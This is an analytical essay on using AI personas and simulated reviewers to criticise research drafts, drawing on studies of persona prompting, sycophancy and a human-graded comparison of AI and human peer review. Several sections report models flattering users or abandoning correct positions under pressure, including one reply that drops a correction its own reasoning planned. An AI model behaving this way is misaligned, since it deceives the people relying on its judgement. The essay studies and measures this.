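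Asking the largest models to answer without a persona first, and then to revise the answer in character, reduced this problem and kept the benefit of expertise. In smaller models it generally made matters worse. An author could try this by getting a neutral review and then asking the model to revise it as an expert, although nobody seems to have tested the procedure on criticism.

Open-ended questions are closer to reviewing. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 of them, with a set of 38 expert roles in fields such as medicine, law and finance. In one condition, the model was given a generic expert role. In another, a search shortlisted roles that suited the question and a second model picked one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition they came from.

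| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

Expert roles made answers deeper but less clear, and overall quality barely changed. On requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain, the model scored slightly higher with a matching expert role than with no role (4.40 against 4.38). On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, it scored lower with the role (4.32 against 4.44). Answers written in a matching expert role were also longer, and model judges often favour length, so they may have overstated the gain in depth.

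In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, made a second version of each without the role, and compared eight models' responses to both. Assigning a role increased expert depth even after they adjusted for response length, but the gain varied a great deal between models. On a five-point scale, the largest Qwen3.5 model rose from 3.24 to 4.20 and GPT-5.4 from 3.45 to 3.83, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 3.25.

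The personas made the models worse at following instructions. Ji and colleagues added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, and the share of responses that met them all was 17 to 30 percentage points lower with the persona in every model. If this carries over to reviewing, a model playing an expert might be more likely to ignore a request to quote the relevant passage or to stop after three criticisms.

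Such a large drop is surprising for the addition of a few words. The eight models ranged from a very small one to GPT-5.4, yet with a persona they all met the constraints between 52% and 60% of the time. Something about the persona prompts might have made certain constraints hard for any model to meet. It would be good to see the result replicated with different prompts.

Invented details are a smaller problem than one might expect from the obedience figures. Ji and colleagues checked for concrete claims that the conversation didn't support, but not whether those claims were true. With a persona, scores on this 100-point measure ranged from 2.5 points worse to 0.9 points better. The average decline disappeared after the adjustment for length, because models playing a role wrote more and so had more room for unsupported claims.

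In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of responses with a persona failed the check. About a third of these failures involved statistics and a quarter involved names of people, institutions or other entities. An author who receives a long review from a simulated expert should check any study or figure it mentions before changing the argument.

### What a persona might still be good for

The best argument for personas is that they direct the model's attention. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user wanted code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. The reply without a persona described a generic prediction method. After the researchers added the words "as a data scientist", the reply included a warning that giving large amounts of fluid, the usual treatment, can be dangerous for people with brain injuries. A reviewer who noticed an equally specific problem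 in a draft would be very useful.

But the author can also direct the model's attention by naming the problem to look for. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play US Supreme Court justices questioning a lawyer. Adding a description of the justice's philosophy and political leaning did not noticeably change how adversarial the questions were. When the prompt also told the model to nitpick logical errors, the questions were more adversarial and the model caught more of the fallacies the researchers had planted.

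This suggests that the explicit instruction had more effect than the character, but the evidence is limited. The researchers also changed the setting to a student competition, and every lawyer in the fallacy test had made an error, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. For the working-from-home draft, asking whether the employees who stayed at home differed from the others might work as well as inventing a labour economist, but the author would have to think of the question first, so a persona is most useful to someone who doesn't know what a specialist would ask.

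A hostile persona might also offset sycophancy, just as an agreeable one might strengthen it. *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (Markhasin, 2025) included a negatively biased reviewer in a long prompt for criticising chemistry papers. Models using the prompt identified major flaws in the method of one test paper. But the prompt also contained detailed instructions for checking the evidence, so the persona may not explain the result, and a single flawed paper cannot show how the reviewer would treat a sound one.

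Several personas might find more problems between them than one would. If critics work independently and have chances p₁, p₂, … of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose a model given a neutral prompt finds an obvious flaw 60% of the time and an obscure statistical one 5% of the time. Three runs would have a 94% chance of finding the obvious flaw but only a 14% chance of finding the obscure one. Now suppose one of the three runs instead simulates a statistician, and finds the obvious flaw 20% of the time and the obscure one 40% of the time. The chance of finding the obvious flaw falls to 87%, but the chance of finding the obscure one rises to 46%.

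These figures are invented, and the statistician would also add false alarms. The right comparison for a panel of personas is the same number of runs of a neutral prompt, because repeated runs alone will turn up new objections. No one appears to have published this comparison for criticism of research, although researchers have tried a tool with several reviewer personas on 20 submissions.

### Imitating particular people

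An author may want to know what a particular critic would say, perhaps because that person is likely to review the paper. Grammarly, a writing assistant, sold a version of this called "expert review", which offered AI-generated advice "inspired" by real writers and academics, apparently without their permission. The company has since withdrawn it and faces a class action lawsuit, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*.

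The advice was also a poor imitation, at least when one journalist tried the tool. Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, submitted a colleague's report of a protest. The tool's version of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, suggested opening with sensory imagery. Newton also knew what the journalist Kara Swisher's advice is like, and found the simulated Swisher's nothing like it. This is an anecdote about one product, and a better model given more of a person's work might do much better.

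More careful imitation can be convincing. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, then asked people to pick out Dennett's answer to each from a set that also contained four of the model's. Experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance but far below the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

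GPT-3 is now very old, so a current model could probably fool more experts. But an answer can sound like Dennett without being what he would say. The participants judged which answer was genuine, which does not measure whether the model took his position or gave his reasons. The questions were also general, whereas an author wants to know how someone would respond to a new argument.

The Supreme Court study comes closer, because it compared generated questions with those the real justices asked. Zhang and colleagues gave eight systems 30 opening statements by lawyers and had each system generate three questions from each of the nine justices. Five systems touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real exchange. When a question had to address every part of an issue to count, the best system covered only 41%.

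These scores pool all nine justices, so they don't show that the simulated Justice Alito raised the points the real one did. The 60% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because each system had 27 attempts. If the attempts were independent and the issues equally easy, a system would reach 60% if each question had just over a 3% chance of touching on any given issue. Nine copies of an unnamed judge might have done equally well, but the study did not test this.

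The models captured some of the justices' manner. People often rated the simulated questions as more realistic than the real ones, partly because real justices sometimes say things that don't test the argument. GPT-4o also asked more neutral questions as Chief Justice Roberts than as Justice Alito, which fits earlier research on the two men. But the models asked a narrower range of questions than the justices did. And when the lawyer switched to arguing for the other side, no system objected more than 10% of the time, although a real justice would presumably have noticed.

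There appears to be no good test of whether models reproduce the objections that named researchers, or members of a school of thought such as Bayesian statistics, make to new arguments. Models can probably give a fair summary of a well-known school's standard objections, because these appear in textbooks, but it is less clear that they can apply them to a new paper as a member of the school would.

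One way to find out would be to collect papers that drew published replies from known critics after a model's training ended. The model would write its own version of each critic's reply, and experts would judge whether it matched the real one better than it matched other critics' replies to the same paper. The test would also need reviews from a neutral prompt, to show whether using the critic's name made a difference. Until someone does this, an author who wants to know how a particular person would object is better off reading what that person has written about similar work, or asking them.

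## Sycophancy when a model plays a role

A model playing a hostile reviewer has still been trained on human approval. It might flatter the author while in character, or raise a good objection and then drop it as soon as the author replies.

### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether pleasant characters agree more. They had 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, play 275 characters, including a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling manufacturers and a therapist for victims of domestic abuse.

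The researchers scored each character's agreeableness with 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, ten each on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The model rated how well each statement described the character, from 1 to 5. To measure sycophancy, the researchers presented the models with 4,950 opinions on 33 topics, such as the view that schools should abolish grades, and used phrases like "Don't you agree?" to ask for agreement. An answer scored 1 for agreeing, 0 for disagreeing, and 0.5 for partly agreeing or disagreeing. Each model also answered as an ordinary assistant.

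In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. The table shows six of the models. Cohen's d is the difference between the more and less agreeable halves of the characters, in standard deviations.

| Model | Correlation | Cohen's d | Score as ordinary assistant | Less agreeable characters | More agreeable characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
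| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 1.28 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | −0.60 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The largest effect size is 2.33 in the paper's abstract but 1.28 in its tables. Even an effect of 1.28 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.06 in the sycophancy score, because the scores of OLMo's characters varied little.

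Having a character at all often mattered more than which character it was. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with the user less than the ordinary assistant did. Less agreement could help authors who use personas, but it doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Llama's characters averaged 0.05, so they rejected nearly every opinion they were shown. The opinions had no correct answers, so the study can't distinguish a character that judges independently from one that disagrees automatically.

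These results may not apply to frontier models. The largest model tested is tiny by current standards, and its correlation was in the opposite direction. The smallest agreed with everything in every role. Shah and colleagues found no clear trend with size, so the results can't be extrapolated to larger models. They also made each model begin its reply with one of four fixed verdicts, whereas a current model reviewing a draft can reason at length before giving a verdict.

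Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used somewhat larger models and did include claims with right answers. They gave the model a role by changing its internal activity directly instead of writing a persona prompt. They took the average difference between a model's activity in a role, such as Skeptic, and its activity as an ordinary assistant. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it answered philosophical questions on which the user had already stated an opinion.

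Gemma 2 27B normally chose the user's opinion 59.7% of the time. Adding the Skeptic role reduced this by 9.6 percentage points, about as much as an adjustment built specifically to reduce sycophancy (8.9 points). The Judge and Devil's Advocate roles also reduced agreement. The results for the second model, Qwen 3 32B, are harder to interpret because random adjustments also reduced its agreement.

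Kelkar and colleagues then gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. In both the Skeptic and Judge roles, it stated the correct fact for all 16 claims, but three of its replies as Devil's Advocate were too unclear to grade. A test of a simulated critic should include true claims, as this one did. But flaws in research arguments are usually much harder to spot than the error in one of the false claims used here, that water is a chemical element.

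### Agreement without flattery

A critic can be sycophantic without sounding flattering. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) proposed three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They tested a Gemma 2 model on about 950 situations involving social pressure, using four prompts for each. Three of the prompts each described a character with a different mode, and the fourth was neutral.

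The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. For each situation, they subtracted the activations under the neutral prompt to isolate the character's effect. A simple classifier could use these differences to tell the three modes apart perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. GPT-4o mini, given only the written replies, identified the condition 57.8% of the time. It recognised 72% of the approval-seeking replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones.

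Different prompts would produce different activations anyway, so perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Jain and colleagues also tried situations meant to bring out each mode without a character prompt, and a classifier was still right 96.7% of the time. However, removing the main directions that distinguished a mode changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so these directions may not cause the agreement.

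If frontier models are similar, telling a critic not to flatter might remove the praise but not the conflict avoidance. The author would then see a sober, hedged review and have little reason to suspect that it had left out the worst problem.

### Concession and capitulation

The draft discussed earlier argues, based on a survey of 400 employees, that working from home makes people less productive. A simulated critic objects that less productive employees may have been more likely to choose remote work, so the survey cannot show that working from home reduced their output. The author replies that 400 people is a large sample for a study of this kind. The critic agrees that this is a fair point, and says that the sample size largely resolves the concern and the argument is stronger than it first appeared.

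The critic has capitulated, because surveying more employees does nothing to remove the problem if employees chose where to work. If the author had instead replied that the company decided by lottery who would work from home, the critic should have withdrawn the objection, and refusing would have been a different kind of failure. A concession is warranted if the reply gives a reason to think the objection is wrong, regardless of the author's tone.

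An author can treat a critic's concession as evidence, just like an objection. The concession's likelihood ratio is the probability that the critic concedes when the author is right, divided by the probability that it concedes when the author is wrong.

Kim and Khashabi (2025) give figures for a rough calculation in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. About half of the original answers were right. In some conditions the user presented the conflicting answer as a rebuttal, and in another the model saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate. The table shows averages across the eight models.

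| Form of the challenge | Switched when first answer was wrong | Switched when first answer was right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 1.8 |
| User's rebuttal with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 1.5 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" and gives the other answer | 64.5% | 42.5% | 1.5 |
| User asserts what the answer should be | 92.9% | 75.7% | 1.2 |

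A bare assertion was the most persuasive challenge and the least informative. Suppose an author thinks an objection has a 50% chance of being right, flatly denies it, and the critic concedes. If these figures applied, that chance would fall only to 45%. If a model instead preferred the author's reply in a side-by-side comparison, it would fall to 36%.

Kim and Khashabi recommend moving the disagreement to a new session and presenting it as an evaluation. An author could paste in the objection and the reply, without saying who wrote either, and ask which is more convincing. This is easy and seems sensible, but it did not help every model. GPT-4o mini abandoned right answers more often when it judged the answer and the rebuttal side by side. Models also differed widely in how often they gave in to a fully reasoned rebuttal. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its right answers and Llama 3.3 70B abandoned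 80.3%.

### Holding an assigned position

A critic might hold out longer if it has been told which side to take. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, as part of a benchmark called SYCON-Bench. They told models to defend a given position on questions such as whether hydroelectricity is sustainable. The user then disagreed four times in the same words and never gave a reason, so no change of position was warranted.

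Larger models and those trained to reason held their positions longest. Over five turns, Qwen2.5 7B held its position for an average of 0.83 turns, the 72-billion-parameter version for 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini for 4.97.

Hong and colleagues also tried a third-person persona, in which the model reasoned as someone called Andrew, an idea from research on people who talk to themselves in the third person. The persona helped the weakest models a great deal, raising Qwen2.5 7B from 0.83 turns to 4.02 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2.44 to 4.56. The strongest models had little room to improve.

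But a model that holds an assigned position may just be playing its role well, and the position could be false. Another part of the benchmark tests something closer to what an author needs. The user's question contained a false assumption, and the model had to correct it and keep correcting it under pressure. The Andrew persona had no consistent effect on this task. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 2.92 turns to 3.43, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 1.90 to 1.73. A persona that makes a critic more stubborn may therefore help it defend bad objections as much as good ones.

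### Newer models under longer pressure

Most models released in 2026 are much more capable, but they still give in to persistent users. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was confidently mistaken, never conceded, and found a new argument at every turn. A conversation counted as a collapse only if the tested model stated the false claim as true without qualification. The table shows how often models collapsed on 100 false factual assumptions and 100 questions based on stereotypes.

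| Model | False assumptions, within 5 turns | False assumptions, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

These figures slightly overstate capitulation on the factual questions, because they include 2 to 8 cases per model in which the model didn't state the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which might have biased the verdicts in its favour. A person who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88.

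In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek correctly said that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at the twelfth turn. In its reasoning for that turn, it called agreeing a lie and planned to include a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Among the models with readable reasoning, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the cases Tang and colleagues analysed where the model gave in. An author who can see a critic's reasoning should probably read it before accepting a concession.

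Few authors would argue with a critic for 25 turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in shorter conversations, with five messages from a simulated user. Without special instructions, the eight models were sycophantic in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to test for it. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a critic's initial review may be much more trustworthy than the discussion that follows.

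An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models also more often ignored or dismissed what users said about their feelings, though authors seeking criticism may not mind that.

An accuracy instruction could also make a critic refuse to give way when it should. To check for this, Pulipaka and colleagues included conversations in which the user produced valid new evidence. Every model updated its view, with or without the instruction. This is reassuring, but the test may have been too easy to detect stubbornness.

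Measures that count every change of position can classify good behaviour as bad. When Pulipaka and colleagues applied SYCON-Bench's scoring to 55 of these conversations, it recorded a change of side in 25, but their own judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those. Models also sometimes change their answers without any pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to control for this by replaying the same conversation without the line of pressure and asking for the answer again.

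### The missing users

All the rebuttals in these experiments came from scripts or other models. Batzner and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier research. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models as sycophantic, even though sycophancy is supposed to be about gaining human approval. They suggest terms such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that examine only what the model wrote.

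Later experiments, such as those by Naveed and Fain, have asked people to rate sycophantic chatbots. But people's perceptions are not enough to identify a bad concession, because an author who has just won an argument with a critic will find it hard to notice that the critic should have held firm.

The lack of realistic rebuttals seems the more serious gap for research arguments. Authors know their subject, so their bad replies can be much more plausible than the claim that traffic lights weigh cars. They may also give up after one exchange, or accept a correct objection that a simulated user would have disputed. There appears to be no study of how often a simulated critic drops valid objections when real authors defend their own drafts.

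Some users try to reduce sycophancy themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 8% of the discussions it examined among ChatGPT users concerned custom prompts or instructions for doing so. People recommended changing the chatbot's persona in its settings and asking neutral questions that give no hint of the preferred answer. The discussions don't establish whether these methods work.

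### Panels that agree too soon

Simulated critics can also give in to each other. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied panels of simulated doctors answering difficult medical questions. They call it "silent agreement" when a panel settles on an answer without meaningful discussion or checking, sometimes even when its members began with different answers. In two existing systems, this happened on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the system and dataset.

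Wang and colleagues attribute most of these systems' errors to silent agreement, but their figures support this only weakly. On one dataset, a system called MedAgents agreed silently on 61.9% of the questions it got wrong, slightly below its rate of 64.0% across all questions. In the other three comparisons, silent agreement was more common among errors, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points.

Their remedy was a dissenter called the Catfish Agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank keeps the sardines lively. It challenges the others when it finds missed diagnoses, weak reasons or inconsistencies in the discussion. The faster the panel converges, the stronger its tone becomes. It can also decide not to intervene, unlike a critic that always objects.

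The researchers tested it with GPT-4o playing every role.

| Panel | Correct answers | Silent agreement on questions of medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No dissenter | 36% | 61.8% |
| Dissenter with a neutral tone | 45% | 23.3% |
| Dissenter with an adjusted tone | 50% | 17.1% |

If the test had 100 questions, as the round percentages suggest, a rough 95% interval for the full 14-point gain runs from about zero to 28. The benefit of adjusting the tone could easily be due to chance. The dissenter also gave the panel more opportunities to reconsider, and the study did not test a panel that did the same amount of extra work without dissent. AFlow, a search-based method without a Catfish Agent, scored 48% on the same dataset with the same model.

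A panel can also give in to a dissenter too easily. In one published example, a team planned to give a kidney patient a newer type of drug that protects the kidneys. The Catfish Agent, posing as a kidney specialist, argued for a blood pressure drug instead, and the whole team switched. The final review restored the original plan. Authors who use a panel should therefore save each critic's objections before the critics see one another's, since a later consensus may hide an objection that was right.

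## Scientists grade human and AI criticisms of the same papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours grading 2,960 individual human and AI criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields. The scientists checked whether the criticisms were right, which nobody did when Yang and colleagues compared human and AI reviews by having a language model classify the criticisms.

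The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and ranged from particle physics to medicine. For each paper, the journal had published the human reviews and the pre-review manuscript was available, so the AI reviewers could work from the same version as the human reviewers.

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each could open supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. They were instructed to give at most five criticisms, the most significant first, with quotations as evidence, or none if the paper had no significant problems. The shortest AI review contained two.

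The scientists graded each criticism in up to three steps:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counted as a no.
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or better left out?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, significant and well supported. These grades cover whether an objection is correct and whether it matters, which are two of the steps in using an objection to improve an argument.

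### Two criticisms of one paper

One of the papers presented a faster way to simulate moving molecules by reusing results from earlier quantum calculations. A human reviewer wrote, in two sentences, that a figure should compare the method with Car–Parrinello molecular dynamics, a common alternative, or that the main text should at least mention it.

An AI reviewer pointed out that the method keeps storing more examples as the simulation runs, and that its central calculation can fail when some of them are nearly identical. It quoted the manuscript, the line of code that performs the calculation without a safeguard, and a warning from the software library's documentation. It also reported that the calculation crashed on such a case.

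The human's criticism required knowing what other chemists normally use, while the AI's required reading the code closely, which human reviewers rarely have time to do.

### Fewer correct points, but more significant ones

After grading the criticisms of a paper, each scientist chose the best and worst human reviews. The table gives averages across papers. Significance scores run from 0 to 2 and cover only correct criticisms.

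| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but their correct points were more significant. GPT-5.2's more significant points outweighed its extra errors, and its lead over the top-rated human on the combined measure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models did about as well as the top-rated human, and all three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

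This does not mean that GPT-5.2 wrote better reviews than the best human. The combined measure is a share of the points made, and the AI reviewers could make only five. Kim and colleagues call this limit a stricter bar for the AI, but it probably raised the AI's scores, because the prompt told the models to submit only their most significant points. The humans could list everything they noticed, including typos.

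The top-rated human made about ten points per paper, of which about five passed all three tests. GPT-5.2 made about four, of which two or three passed. A human who had submitted only their five best points could easily have had a pass rate above 60%. Even the lowest-rated humans received 244 passing grades in total, nearly as many as GPT-5.2's 259.

The scientists also compared whole reviews, where the AI looked less impressive. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, Claude on 32.1%, and Gemini on 30.3%.

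### How far to trust the grades

Two scientists independently graded 908 of the criticisms. They agreed about significance only 59.9% of the time. They agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, but they rated most criticisms correct, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to this problem. On this measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, the scientists scored 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

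The averages are therefore more reliable than any single grade. Random disagreement between graders tends to hide differences between reviewers, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's lead. A bias for AI could explain it, because the graders could tell which criticisms came from AI. Their forms referred to "AI Reviewer 1" and so on, and the layout of the AI reviews would have identified them anyway. But the graders could also have been biased against AI, and it is hard to say whether knowing the source raised or lowered the AI reviewers' grades.

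The scientists spent an average of about seven minutes on each grade, which is often too little to check a claim about someone's code. One assumed, without running the code, that the researchers had not made the mistake the AI described.

Using papers that were already public also caused problems. The AI reviewers sometimes cited work that appeared after the manuscript, and one scientist marked a criticism incorrect for this reason while accepting its substance. Public papers may also have helped the AI reviewers. One AI review cited the published version of the paper it was reviewing, and the models may have seen some of the papers, and even their human reviews, during training. Blocking a few websites would not prevent that, and an author with a new draft may not have the same advantage.

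### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists could add comments to their grades, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' faults into 16 kinds. Because comments were optional, the counts reflect what bothered the graders and are a poor guide to how often each fault occurred.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI did not know the conventions of the subfield. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The grader agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to publish it.

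In another case, Claude objected that an ecology paper had projected global species losses from models whose main factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The grader replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and called 36% impressive.

An author should be slower than a journal to dismiss this sort of objection. It may be unreasonable to reject an ecology paper for using a weak model when the field can't do better, but that model is still a weak basis for a global projection. One grader discounted an AI reviewer's concern with statistical rigour partly because machine-learning researchers no longer care much about it. Other reviewers may let the problem pass for the same reason, even if the argument is unsound.

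Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers saying something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript explained that correction in an equation and several lines of text. Gemini reported that a paper on a new MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods, but the description was there, without a subheading.

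Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of tracking long documents, since the AI reviewers summarised earlier material when they ran out of room. This is plausible for the air pollution paper, but the MRI case looks more like a failure to recognise a section without its usual label. An author can dismiss such false alarms quickly because they know what the paper contains, but a colleague who reads only the AI's review cannot.

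The AI reviewers also inflated minor problems and made unrealistic demands. GPT-5.2 devoted a whole criticism to an apparent typo in a figure caption, 1,000 instead of 100. Claude objected that a study of psychiatric and neurological disorders relied on gene data from healthy brains. The grader accepted the point but said the researchers could not realistically do anything about it.

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. It called for major issues and required five to seven sentences of comment on every quotation, so even a small point would have looked serious. The prompt may also explain some complaints about length, such as one about a review with six paragraphs on biological effects, when the MRI paper it reviewed was mainly about engineering. A shorter format might have reduced these problems, but the study used only one prompt.

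The graders praised the AI reviewers most often for their attention to statistics and method (45 comments), followed by their reading of code (28). In one paper, researchers reported that a wireless health monitor took up to 800 measurements a second. Gemini found a half-second delay in the code that would limit the monitor to about two measurements a second. The grader said that if the researchers had used this code, the paper's core data were wrong, and that a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

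### When simulated reviewers agree

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues counted two points as the same if they concerned the same part of the paper and the same fault. They used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs. On 164 test pairs that people had labelled, it identified 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs.

False matches matter a great deal when real ones are rare. The researchers corrected for them with this formula:

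true rate = (observed rate − false-match rate) / (detection rate − false-match rate)

GPT-5.4 matched 6.0% of the pairs from two different human reviewers. The true rate is therefore about (0.060 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032), or just over 3%, so roughly half the apparent matches were probably false. For pairs from two different AI reviewers, the corrected rate was 20.9%, about six times as high. That multiple is imprecise because the 95% interval for humans runs from 0 to 7.7%, but the AI reviewers clearly repeated each other more.

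The next table shows how many of one human reviewer's points other reviewers also covered.

| | Another human | One AI reviewer | Three AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the same part of the paper | 43.8% | 64.2% | 83.0% |
| Made the same criticism | 25.8% | 27.1% | 46.3% |

Three AI reviewers thus predict fairly well which parts of a paper human reviewers will focus on, but much less well what they will say about them. The AI panel also missed about 41% of the human criticisms that passed all three tests, so an author should not be reassured when the panel doesn't raise a problem.

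About 26% of the AI reviewers' points matched no human point (95% interval 16% to 35%). The scientists judged 81.8% of these unmatched points correct, compared with 84.4% of the points that a human had also made. The unmatched points were somewhat less significant, and 48.1% passed all three tests, compared with 54.8% of the matched ones.

An author who runs several simulated reviewers will naturally take an objection more seriously if they all raise it. In one study of deaths during the pandemic, researchers added deaths from heat and cold to deaths from COVID-19, assuming the two were independent. All three AI reviewers objected that the pandemic could have changed people's vulnerability to extreme temperatures. The grader thought the objection was valid but said the core insight was identical each time.

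The models can also make the same misjudgement. In their criticisms of a physics paper, Claude and Gemini both called for more satellite observations, and the grader thought both had ignored how hard such data are to obtain.

Data from 53 of the papers can be used to estimate how well agreement between reviewers predicts the quality of a criticism. Three AI reviewers together made 12.7 criticisms per paper, including 3.1 that only one of them made. About 58% of these unshared criticisms passed all three tests. The published averages imply that about 59% of the shared ones did too, so agreement between AI reviewers was almost no indication of quality. With three human reviewers, 34% of unshared criticisms and about 51% of shared ones passed.

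The likelihood ratio is about 1.0 for agreement between AI reviewers and about 1.4 for agreement between humans. These are rough calculations from rounded averages, and false matches could hide a modest difference in either group. The tests also combine correctness with significance, so agreement might still be evidence of correctness alone. But an author who treats three matching AI objections as three independent confirmations is almost certainly making a mistake.

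The AI reviewers all had the same prompt and the same ordered list of criteria, which probably increased the overlap. Different instructions might reduce it. But these were models from three companies, and several characters played by one model could easily overlap more. The study did not test either possibility.

The same pattern appeared when Kim and colleagues asked three newer models to grade the criticisms. The models agreed with each other about significance 85% to 89% of the time, but with individual scientists only 54% to 65%. They seem to share a standard for what matters that differs from the scientists', and their agreement does not show that this standard is right.

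Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more promising than relying on several AI reviewers. Two humans and one AI made 3.9 points per paper that passed all three tests and that no other reviewer on the panel made. Three humans made just as many, but with more points to read, and three AI reviewers made only 1.8. This measure understates the AI panel's usefulness because it excludes good points that more than one reviewer made, which an author would still want to hear once. If each repeated point came from two or three reviewers, the AI panel made about four different useful points per paper and the human panel about seven.

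### Using models to grade criticism

Repeating a 469-hour study for every new model would take too much time, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, an automated version that covers 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of a reviewer's points that an AI judge rates as passing all three tests. Recall is the share of good human criticisms that the reviewer also makes, so finding a real problem that the humans missed does not raise it.

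The AI judge seems to be more generous than the scientists, as the results for the three original models suggest.

| Reviewer | Points that passed, according to scientists | Points that passed, according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
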